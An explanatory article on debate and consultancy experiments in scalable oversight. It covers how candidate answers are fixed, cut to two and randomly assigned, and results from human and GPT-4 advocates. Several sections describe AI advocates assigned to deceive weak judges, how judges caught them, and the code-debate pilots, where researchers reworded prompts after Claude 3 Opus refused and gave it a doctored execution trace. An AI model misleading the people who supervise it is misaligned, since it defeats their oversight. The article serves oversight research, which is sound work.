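# Why debate and consultancy experiments depend on fixed candidate answers

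## How experiments with strong advocates and weak judges work

Debate and consultancy are two methods for getting a true answer from an AI model that knows more than the person questioning it. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. In a consultancy, a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The advocates are usually strong language models, though people sometimes stand in for them. The judge is a person or a weaker model that cannot work out the answer alone. Researchers test both methods in experiments to find out whether such a judge ends up believing the true answer or just whichever answer was argued well.

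### The supervision problem

Companies train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If they cannot, training teaches the assistant to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

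How soon the raters fail depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that people can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. People cannot show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. On even harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to find, and if another AI system points to a flaw, the human may be unable to tell whether the criticism is sound. Researchers call the problem of supervising models under these conditions scalable oversight, and they want methods that keep working after models overtake their supervisors.

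Such a method is hard to test on questions that nobody can check, because nobody can tell whether it worked. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, therefore used a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. They ask the non-experts to get good results from the model without expert help, and experts grade the results at the end.

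Bowman and colleagues also made a simplification that nearly all debate and consultancy experiments share. They used multiple-choice questions and graded responses against the answer key, the dataset's record of which option is right, instead of asking experts. Their participants, who only chatted with an unreliable assistant, beat the assistant's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided accuracy by up to 36. The researchers left out one participant in each group of five, because those two did so well alone (84% and 89%) that the model could do little to help them. A sandwiching experiment needs a gap between judge and model, and the experimenters have to make sure that it exists. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design beyond quizzes, to non-experts who direct a model that writes software.

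### A debate and a consultancy on one question

An invented example shows how a session runs. In a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, Captain Orrin turns her supply ship around within sight of the colony that is waiting for it. The question is why she turns back, and the experimenters list two candidate answers before any arguing starts:

- A: She has learned that the colonists carry a disease.
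- B: Her ship has too little fuel to land and take off again.

In the story, Orrin reads a message from the colony's doctor. Later, she tells her crew that the fuel is low. Minutes after that, when she is alone, she hangs her cap over a fuel gauge that shows the tank is two-thirds full. The answer key marks A as right.

Michael and colleagues at New York University ran sessions like this with people in every role, many of them from the university's debate team. The example follows their rules. Both debaters read the whole story and can go back to it at any time, but the judge never sees it. The experimenters randomly assign A to one debater and B to the other, and each debater tries to raise the probability that the judge gives to their assigned answer.

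The judge reads the question and the two candidate answers and states a starting probability, here 50% for each. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The platform highlights certified quotations in yellow so the judge knows those words appear in the story, but anything else a debater writes may be false.

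The debater for B quotes Orrin's announcement to the crew, and the debater for A quotes the doctor's message. The judge finds the announcement more direct, moves to 65% for B, and asks why a captain would give her own crew a false reason. From here the speakers take turns. The debater for A quotes the line about the cap and the gauge, and the debater for B answers that the reading dates from an earlier day. The judge moves to 70% for A and asks for the sentence that shows when the reading was taken. The debater for A quotes it, the debater for B has no reply, and the judge ends the session at 90% for A. Everyone sees the answer key only after the session ends.

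Those closing probabilities are the judge's verdict, and the scoring rule gives the judge a reason to report them honestly. The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Before the deduction for length, 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, an even split scores −1, and 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. The deduction makes the judge stop once another round is unlikely to help much, and it keeps the debaters from slowly revealing the entire story.

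In a consultancy on the same question, the judge still sees both candidate answers but hears from only one advocate, who is assigned an answer to defend at random. The consultant may write 1,500 characters per turn, 500 of them quotation, so the judge gets as much material per round as from two debaters. Suppose the consultant is defending B. The opening message quotes the announcement to the crew and leaves out the gauge. The judge may ask whether anything in the story casts doubt on the captain's word, and the consultant may answer with a harmless passage about the engine room. No opponent will bring up the gauge, so the judge has to guess that something is missing and ask for it. A consultant defending A would quote the gauge at once, but the judge would still have no way to know that this consultant was defending the correct answer.

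Withheld evidence was the most common problem in the human consultancies. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the sessions judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge's position to that of people who use AI systems, who often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

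Later experiments used language models as advocates and tightened the format. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length at three rounds and had both debaters write at the same time each round. Debaters got 150 words per argument and consultants got 300, so both kinds of transcript had at most 900 words. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones. The advocates could also reason in notes that the judge never saw. Some judges were people and others were language models. The researchers ran the consultancy twice for every question, once for each candidate answer.

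Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used only models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their main advocate was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from that model down to the much smaller Gemma 7B. They also had the judges answer questions directly, with no advocate. Researchers need this comparison to tell whether a debate helped the judge or merely did less harm than a consultancy.

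### The two datasets

Most of these experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *QuALITY* (2021). It contains 6,737 questions on English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote questions with one right answer and three wrong ones, called distractors. Annotators with unlimited time then checked that every question had a single best answer. Other annotators had less than a minute with the text, and the 3,360 questions that most of them got wrong form a subset called HARD. When three new readers had unlimited time, their majority vote matched the answer key on 89.1% of the HARD questions they tried.

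The debate experiments draw mainly on HARD questions about old science-fiction stories and keep only two of the four answer options. One question asks for the greatest fear of a character named Russell, and the options are "disappointment", "madness", "being lost and alone" and "living forever". The correct answer is "being lost and alone", but a person who has not read the story can only guess. In the sessions of Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of the debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. Hiding the story therefore reliably creates a gap between advocates and judge. The gap is only in information, since the judge may reason just as well as the debaters and would need no help if allowed to read the story.

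GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) lets researchers study a gap in expertise. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-option questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right after more than half an hour each with open access to the web. Guessing gives 25%. A typical question states the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues ran GPQA with two options and no accompanying text. The judge and debaters saw the same material, so any advantage had to come from knowledge or skill. They also ran a version in which only the advocates had an article explaining the answer.

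On Diamond, the hardest 198 of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer covers new models because scores have reached their ceiling. A leading model could therefore be a very capable advocate on GPQA, but it would be a poor stand-in for a judge who cannot check the answer. For that role, an experimenter needs a much weaker model or a person from outside the field.

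### The debate game of 2018

These experiments descend from a game that Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed as a way of training models. Its simplest version has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements and decides which agent wins.
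5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

The agents choose their own answers. The judge picks a winning agent rather than a winning answer, and the suggested instruction is that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing".

The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge could not have weighed every fact about every destination, but by the end only has to assess a statement about passports. An agent that changes its answer halfway, say to Hawaii, should lose because it has admitted that it could not defend its original answer.

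The game depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent will expose anything else. Two agents that play this way may well give the same answer, which rule 2 allows.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence x for H to check, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the form becomes "there is an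 x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", so x counts only if it survives every possible reply. With a polynomial number of alternating moves, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes that both agents play perfectly and that the judge never errs in applying its own test, so experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge real arguments well enough.

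In the original 2018 proposal, the user wants the answer that an agent gives in step 2. The debate trains the agents to open with answers they can defend, and once they have learned to do so, a user can stop at step 2 and skip the argument. In most experiments since then, the advocates have instead received their answers from a dataset. Michael and colleagues list this among their changes to the 2018 game. They gave each debater an answer to defend, so that one side was always right and the other always wrong, and they asked judges which answer the question's writer had marked as correct instead of which debater deserved to win. Khan and colleagues also assigned answers, as did Kenton and colleagues in their main comparison. In the consultancies of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a single expert still argues for one candidate answer.

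## Cutting four answer options to two

Experimenters cut a QuALITY or GPQA question from four options to two by discarding two wrong answers before the debate or consultancy starts. They differ on which wrong answer to keep, and that choice affects how hard the question is for the judge.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The first debate experiments on QuALITY set a minimum standard for the wrong answer, or distractor. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for two options per question and showed the arguments to judges who had 90 seconds with the story. A distractor qualified if at least three of five hurried readers had picked it, or if more than half of the people who had read the whole text called it the best distractor. The researchers dropped questions that had no qualifying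 distractor.

Michael and colleagues used only the votes of annotators who had checked QuALITY without a time limit. These annotators had named the best distractor for each question, and the researchers kept whichever one got the most votes. Each question had few voters, with three annotators for 59% of the questions and five for the rest.

Khan and colleagues also kept the best distractor. For their experiments with human judges, they checked every question and its answer pair by hand and removed questions with options such as "all of the above" or "none of the above". Those options refer to the rest of the list and stop making sense when half of it is gone.

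Khan and colleagues wanted a strong wrong answer because models trained with RLHF tend towards honesty, and a debater with a weak answer often concedes. If the debater for the wrong answer always conceded, the judge would score 100% and the experiment would not test debate. A good distractor has passages in the story that seem to support it, which the debater can quote. Khan and colleagues found MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, less suitable for debate because it is often very hard to construct a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

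Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, and for multiple-choice datasets they generally picked the wrong answer at random. This requires no annotator votes, so it works on any multiple-choice dataset. But a random draw from three wrong answers picks the strongest one only a third of the time, so on the other two thirds of questions, one debater defends a weak answer even though a stronger one was available.

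QuALITY was the exception, because Kenton and colleagues reused 400 questions that Khan and colleagues had already prepared. As a result, the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study always saw the best distractor on QuALITY, but usually did not on MMLU and GPQA. Differences in judge accuracy across these tasks therefore partly reflect how the distractors were selected. Comparing debate with consultancy within one task is safer, since both use the same kind of answer pair.

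In the version of GPQA with an article, the debater for the wrong answer has to find supporting quotations in that article, which an expert wrote to explain why a different answer is right.

### Making a wrong answer where the dataset has none

Some datasets have no options to cut. GSM8K, for example, consists of 8,500 school-level word problems, each with a number as its answer. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short Python programs per problem and ran them. They used a program that produced the dataset's number as the right option and one that produced a different number as the wrong option. For a problem about four boxes of six pens and three loose pens, the right program might calculate 4 × 6 + 3 = 27 and the wrong one 4 × (6 + 3) = 36.

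These wrong options are mistakes that a model made. However, the method cannot produce a pair for a problem that the model solves in all 32 attempts. It also checks only the final number, so a "right" program may contain a faulty step that does not change that number.

PrOntoQA is a set of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion such as "Fae is not herbivorous" follows. The dataset includes the correct chain of reasoning, which Kenton and colleagues used as the right option. They made the wrong option by reversing statements in that chain, changing "is" to "is not" or the reverse. A careful judge, who can see the facts, could find the altered lines without help. For BoolQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, they didn't need to make a wrong option because each question has only two possible answers.

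Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took each pair of answers from the debaters themselves. They gave two strong models multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept the questions that exactly one model answered correctly. This left 620 cases from two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model defended its original answer, so none had to argue for an answer it had rejected. The researchers still needed the answer key to select the questions.

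### What guessing is worth

Cutting four options to two doubles the score for pure guessing, from 25% to 50%. A simple model shows how much it raises other scores. Suppose the judge knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. With *n* options, the judge's accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

If a judge knows the answers to half the questions and guesses on the rest (*k* = 0.5), accuracy is 62.5% with four options and 75% with two. Judges in the human debates of Michael and colleagues reached 84% with two options, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.68 and would give 76% with four. The 65% that experts scored on the four-option version of GPQA corresponds to about 77% with two. These conversions are rough because they assume that judges can't use partial knowledge to rule out options, as they often can, and that all distractors are equally tempting. With two options,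 a strong distractor can pull a judge's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the debaters defended two answers, but the judge could choose any option on the longer list. The weak judges averaged 19.6% without help and 49.2% after a debate, an apparent gain of about 30 points.

Most of that gain could come from learning which two answers the debaters were defending. The researchers chose questions where one of the two was always right, so a judge who flipped a coin between them would score 50%. In seven of the twelve combinations of judge, dataset and model pair, the judge scored below 50% after a debate. A judge can do this by siding with the wrong debater or picking an option neither debater defended.

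Judges scored 62.1% with the researchers' own method, in which the two models may change their answers and try to agree. They would have scored 64.6% by always siding with the stronger model in each pair, though a judge would not know in advance which model that was. So even with a full list of options, the right baseline for a debate between two answers is a coin flip between them.

### Proof by elimination

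The judge in a two-option experiment also knows that one of the listed answers is right. The instructions usually leave no other possibility. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, model judges read a debate over two opposing statements and must reply with "Statement 1" or "Statement 2". Participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assessed answers from a model whose prompt listed two answers and added, "Exactly one of the answers above is correct."

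Because one of the two answers is guaranteed to be correct, any proof that B is false is also a proof that A is true, so a debater can win without offering any evidence for their own answer. In a consultancy, a judge who sees that the consultant is defending an impossible answer can choose the other one without hearing any argument for it.

Captain Orrin's story shows how this can go wrong. The candidate answers were that the colonists carry a disease (A) and that the ship is short of fuel (B). If the real explanation were that the ship's owners had ordered Orrin home, both answers would be wrong. The debater for A could still refute B by quoting the line about the fuel gauge, which shows the tank two-thirds full. A judge who believes that one of the two answers must be right would then have to accept A, which is false, because of an accurate quotation and a sound argument against B.

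A judge who allows for "neither" would react differently. If the new evidence rules out B without favoring either of the other two possibilities, the judge's new probability for A is *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(N)), where *p*(A) and *p*(N) are the judge's starting probabilities for A and for neither.

| Starting probabilities: A, B, neither | A after B drops out | Neither after B drops out |
|---|---|---|
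| 50%, 50%, 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 67% | 33% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 11% | 89% |

In the last row, a complete refutation of B raises the judge's probability for A by about one percentage point. To accept A, this judge would need evidence for A itself, such as the doctor's message.

The inference is even weaker when the debater has refuted only an argument for B. An inexperienced debater may argue poorly for a true answer, so how much the judge should conclude from the refutation depends on how good the debaters are. Michael and colleagues describe a cautious policy for this situation, in which the judge decides only when one side has positively proved its answer. But the judge can then no longer treat an argument as sound just because the opponent failed to refute it, and much of the 2018 proposal's power comes from that inference.

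One experiment did let judges abstain. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reused the earlier pairs and added a round of counter-arguments. The payment scheme at first made it worthwhile to abstain below 60% confidence, and later below 75%. With this change, the share of abstentions among judges who read the opening arguments rose from 6.8% to 26.1%. The arguments did not make judges more accurate under either scheme. Abstaining meant that the judge could not tell which answer was right, so a judge who believed both were wrong had no way to say so.

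### Why two debaters are easier than four

With two answers, each debater has one opponent, and any doubt about the opponent's answer helps their own. With three, if the debater for A spends a turn refuting B, the debater for C benefits just as much without doing any work, so each debater has a reason to leave the refuting to someone else. Two debaters who are behind may also join forces against the leader, even if the leader is defending the right answer.

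Adding debaters also quickly creates practical problems. Under the word limits of Khan and colleagues, four debaters would produce 1,800 words, twice as many as a consultant. Keeping the total at the original 900 would leave each debater 75 words per turn to defend one answer and reply to three opponents.

Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. With four answers, covering every possible order would take 24 judgements per debate.

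Consultancy with four options would need four sessions per question, one for each answer, and the consultant would be arguing for the correct answer in only one of them. A judge who correctly distrusted the consultant would still have three answers to choose from.

An experimenter could keep all four options and still have only two debaters at a time. Matching every answer against every other takes six debates per question, and in three of them both answers are wrong. A knockout takes three debates, one of which is always between two wrong answers. The right answer has to win twice, so if the judge picks it 84% of the time in each debate, and the debates are independent, it wins the knockout about 71% of the time. None of the experiments described here used either arrangement.

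Michael and colleagues compare debate with market making, a method Hubinger proposed in 2020 that works with any number of answers. In market making, a single AI agent learns to produce arguments that change a judge model's predictions as much as possible. The judge model learns to predict what a person would believe after hearing all the arguments. Its predictions can cover every possible answer because no answer needs its own advocate.

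### Which questions remain

The experimenters also discard questions. For a score against an answer key to mean anything, the key has to be right, and the judge must not be able to do well without help. Khan and colleagues kept a QuALITY question only if it met five conditions:

- Every annotator with unlimited time chose the right answer.
- Fewer than half of the annotators with limited time did.
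- Every annotator with unlimited time called the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Those annotators gave an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the story a reader needs.
- The question writer's answer matched the annotators' choice.

The filters left 691 questions for the experiments with model judges. Only 200 were usable for human judges, because a person who has judged one question about a story already knows something relevant to the next question about it.

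Michael and colleagues applied similar filters. They started from the HARD subset, kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and removed those that a reader could answer from one or two sentences. Both groups used only science-fiction stories, so that judges could not rely on their knowledge of the world. Kenton and colleagues also left out MMLU's business ethics questions because they lack clearly right and wrong answers.

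These rules remove the questions on which careful readers of the story disagree. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but a supervisor may most want help with questions that divide experts. Michael and colleagues note that debate could work differently on political, ethical or ideologically charged questions. They also note that their judges began without strong opinions, so the experiment did not test whether a debate can correct a firm belief.

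The choice of questions also affects judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports results separately for easy and hard questions. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on easy questions and 65.7% on hard ones. In consultancies with a single consultant, the figures were 73.5% and 56.7%. Accuracy was about nine points higher with debate in both groups, and about 17 points lower on hard questions under either method. A study that filters its questions more strictly can therefore report much lower accuracy even if its debates work just as well.

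### Errors in the answer key

Some bad questions get through the filters, so even a perfect judge would not score 100%. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, to rate the official answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). The debaters gave a 3, meaning that the answer was arguable, 10% of the time. They gave a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%. The researchers counted each 3 as a 50% chance of being right and estimated that the highest score a judge could expect was about 92.5%.

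Khan and colleagues measured a ceiling directly by giving the full story to a judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. The two figures come from different question sets and methods, so their exact match is a coincidence, but both suggest that a judge's score should be compared with a ceiling in the low nineties.

Michael and colleagues' ceiling may be too low. It implies that the answer key could account for 7.5 percentage points of error, nearly half of the 16% of human debates in which judges chose wrongly. When the researchers reviewed those debates one by one, they found that only 13% of the errors involved a bad question, meaning one that rests on a false assumption or has a plainly wrong official answer. In the consultancies, bad questions played a part in 4% of the errors. These percentages represent only about three debates and one consultancy, so the difference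 between the two methods means little.

The researchers suggest that the gap arose because the judge's goal was to pick the writer's answer, and debaters could often guess that answer even when they thought it was wrong. Judges could do the same, and would score a point for guessing what the writer intended. On a flawed question, the judge is deciding which of the two options the writer would have chosen, and this always has an answer, even when neither option is true.

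Ambiguity varies greatly between datasets. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, twelve from PrOntoQA and twelve from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In six of the TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the debater for the wrong answer won by interpreting it to fit that answer. In PrOntoQA, the right answer follows from the listed facts by logic alone, and eleven of the twelve errors were mistakes in the judge's own reasoning.

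## Assigning each advocate an answer at random

In most experiments, the researchers decide which advocate defends which of the two candidate answers, either by drawing at random or by running each question twice with the answers swapped. This gives them a clean test of the judge, but it also means that about half of the arguments come from an advocate told to defend a false answer.

### What random assignment controls for

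Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge who cannot see the story can tell a true answer from a false one, so they assigned the answers to ensure that every debate had one of each. The game that Irving and colleagues proposed does not ensure this, because its agents choose their own answers. Two good agents may both open with the right answer. That is a success for training, but it doesn't test the judge, who endorses the truth whichever agent wins. If both agents open with the same mistake, the judge has no right answer to pick.

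The assignment has to be random so that the judge can't infer the true answer from who is speaking. If the true answer always went to Debater A, or to the more skilled debater, a judge could score well without following the arguments. Michael and colleagues also hid how long each debater took to write, because debaters with the false answer often took longer. Their platform held back each round's statements until both debaters had submitted theirs.

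Assigning answers also prevents advocates from choosing the answer they believe. A capable model that could choose would usually defend the true answer. Judges could then score well by trusting it, and researchers could not tell how much of that score came from the model's accuracy and how much from the judges' discernment. When researchers assign the answers, they can compare how persuasive the same model is when it defends a true answer and when it defends a false one.

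Random assignment matters most in a consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. If consultants chose their answers and were right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90%. If a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, a judge who always agrees or always disagrees scores 50%. The judge of a consultancy therefore starts from the same even odds as the judge of a debate, which makes the two scores comparable.

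### A worst case of training on human approval

Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a baseline partly because they see it as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person who lacks the relevant knowledge deals with a single expert who may be unreliable. Researchers have already seen early signs of this in sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

In RLHF, a model may gradually start misleading people without being asked to. A consultant assigned a false answer misleads the judge on purpose, so the experimenter doesn't have to wait for the problem to appear. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the even split between true and false answers is also artificial, because a model trained with RLHF may be right much more than half the time.

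"Worst case" describes the consultant's intent better than its pattern of errors, because random assignment spreads false answers evenly over easy and hard questions. A model that had learned to seek approval would be wrong mainly where people are easy to fool, which could be worse for the judge. One proposed alternative is to let the consultant choose its answer. The judge in these consultancies can cross-examine the expert for as many rounds as seem worthwhile, while an RLHF rater often just compares finished outputs.

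### The experiment with human and AI advocates

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all New York University employees at the time, to serve as both advocates and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. GPT-4 replaced the human advocates in some sessions, but the judge was always a person.

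| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round (characters) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies (p = 0.04). Judges also needed fewer rounds in debates, which were about two-thirds as long and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more because nobody had reason to trust their unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

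Consultancy looks even worse by judge score. A judge who gave both answers equal probability and ended the session immediately would have scored −1. Only human debate averaged higher. In the other three settings, judges lost more points through confident mistakes and the deduction for extra rounds than they gained from the arguments.

The evidence for the 10-point gap is decent but not overwhelming. Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy format in June 2023, so they ran the consultancies later than many of the debates and with a somewhat different group of people. When they adjusted for differences between individual judges, the gap was still significant, but barely (p = 0.0487). Judges also varied a lot, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them.

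Some of the remaining errors in human debates look avoidable. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could challenge their final reasoning. In 46% of them, the debater with the true answer did not use important evidence from the story.

One question that Michael and colleagues ran in all four settings shows what the opponent contributes. In the story, a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

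In the human debate, the judge at first leaned towards the wrong answer. The debater for the right answer then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. By the end, the judge gave the right answer a 99% probability.

In the human consultancy, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. The judge asked what a dishonest advocate would say for the other side. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice, and called the scapegoat theory a "tough sell". The consultant had earlier quoted the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never quoted the one in which he leaves it in the car. After eleven messages from the consultant, the judge gave up with 60% confidence in the wrong answer, suspecting that some evidence was still hidden.

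### When the AI argued for a falsehood

When GPT-4 was the advocate, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and neither figure differed significantly from the results with human advocates. The reason seems to be how GPT-4 handled false answers.

| Consultant | Judge accuracy when the consultant defended the wrong answer |
|---|---|
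| Human | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 87% |

Human consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Strangely, judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one. This difference could be chance, since it amounts to about five verdicts if the 76 sessions were split evenly between right and wrong answers. The difference between GPT-4 and human consultants is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

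Michael and colleagues suggest that once GPT-4 contradicted itself or made a good case for the other answer, the judge could be fairly sure it was arguing for the wrong one. An honest consultant gave no such clue, so the judge kept wondering whether a lie was still to come. Judges also learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, or about the other answer, because GPT-4's reply would often reveal that it was lying. They treated arguments with few quotations as another warning sign.

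GPT-4 was a weak liar even though its prompts told it never to concede its answer. Michael and colleagues think this may come partly from RLHF, which trains models to be helpful and honest. The main drawback of assigning answers is therefore that some advocates have to argue for false ones. The researchers want to know whether a judge can catch a capable adversary, but they may instead be measuring how well a model trained to be honest can act dishonestly.

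A consultant that lies poorly can distort the comparison between debate and consultancy, because it makes consultancy look safe and leaves an opposing debater little room to improve the judge's accuracy. If GPT-4 had fooled judges as often as the human consultants did, accuracy in its consultancies would have been about 67% instead of 80%. That would have been well below the 78% for debate, although a better liar might have lowered accuracy in debate too.

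Michael and colleagues warn against training debaters only from models that have already learned to be honest. Successful dishonest strategies might then appear only in more capable models, after honest debaters had missed the chance to learn to counter them.

### False answers and disbelieved answers

An advocate assigned a false answer may not know that it is false. If the model has misread the question, the debater assigned the wrong answer can defend it sincerely, while the debater assigned the right answer has to argue against its own belief. Researchers can use an answer key to check which answers are true, but not which ones the model believes.

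In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of belief using moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no answer key, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common reply as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's position changed, which left 145 of the original 300. In the main debates, each model argued both sides of every question against each of the others, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

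All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. They also did better as consultants when they believed their position, whether they chose it or the researchers assigned it. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated the arguments that debaters made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence.

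These findings seem to conflict. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. A simpler explanation is the judge's own opinions. Across repeated debates on a question, Haiku picked the same side about 85% of the time, no matter which models were arguing. If Haiku shared many of the debaters' moral views, debaters defending their own beliefs often argued for what it already accepted, and would win more often even if their arguments were no better.

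The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that disbelief makes a model argue badly. It also involves opinions, which a model can defend from either side without denying any fact. Defending the wrong answer to a question with a checkable answer is much harder.

### The abandoned code debates

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how a team including Bowman, Khan and Michael tried such questions. They wanted a wider gap between judge and advocate than hiding a story from the judge creates, so they asked people who could not program to judge questions about computer code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had invented the other as a plausible mistake. The judges could search the web.

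The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy functions. Judges were right in eight of the ten debates and all ten consultancies. Both wrong verdicts concerned the same function, which appears to convert a number to another base. The usual conversion gives 22, but a bug makes the function return 222. A model that recognised the usual conversion but missed the bug would have concluded that 22 was correct.

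Most of the arguments for wrong answers were poor. One function counted the sentences that begin with the word "I" in the input "Hello world". The right output was 0, but one consultant had to defend 1. When the judge pressed for a reason, the consultant appealed to the function's "abstract" logic and a "metaphorical" reading of how sentences begin. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

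For the second pilot, the team switched to Claude 3 Opus and much harder functions. Opus refused to take part if the prompt suggested misleading the judge, so the team removed those instructions. On easy questions it still often refused or switched to arguing for the correct answer. The team also gave the dishonest advocate a doctored record of the program's steps to make its case more concrete, but this helped only a little.

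Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the advocates with the correct answer also started making mistakes. Judges were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies. They gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant was defending the wrong one, but only about 66% when the consultant was defending the right one, the same odd pattern that Michael and colleagues had found with GPT-4. But the reported averages imply that only two of the ten consultants were assigned the wrong answer, because random assignment can produce an uneven split in such a small pilot.

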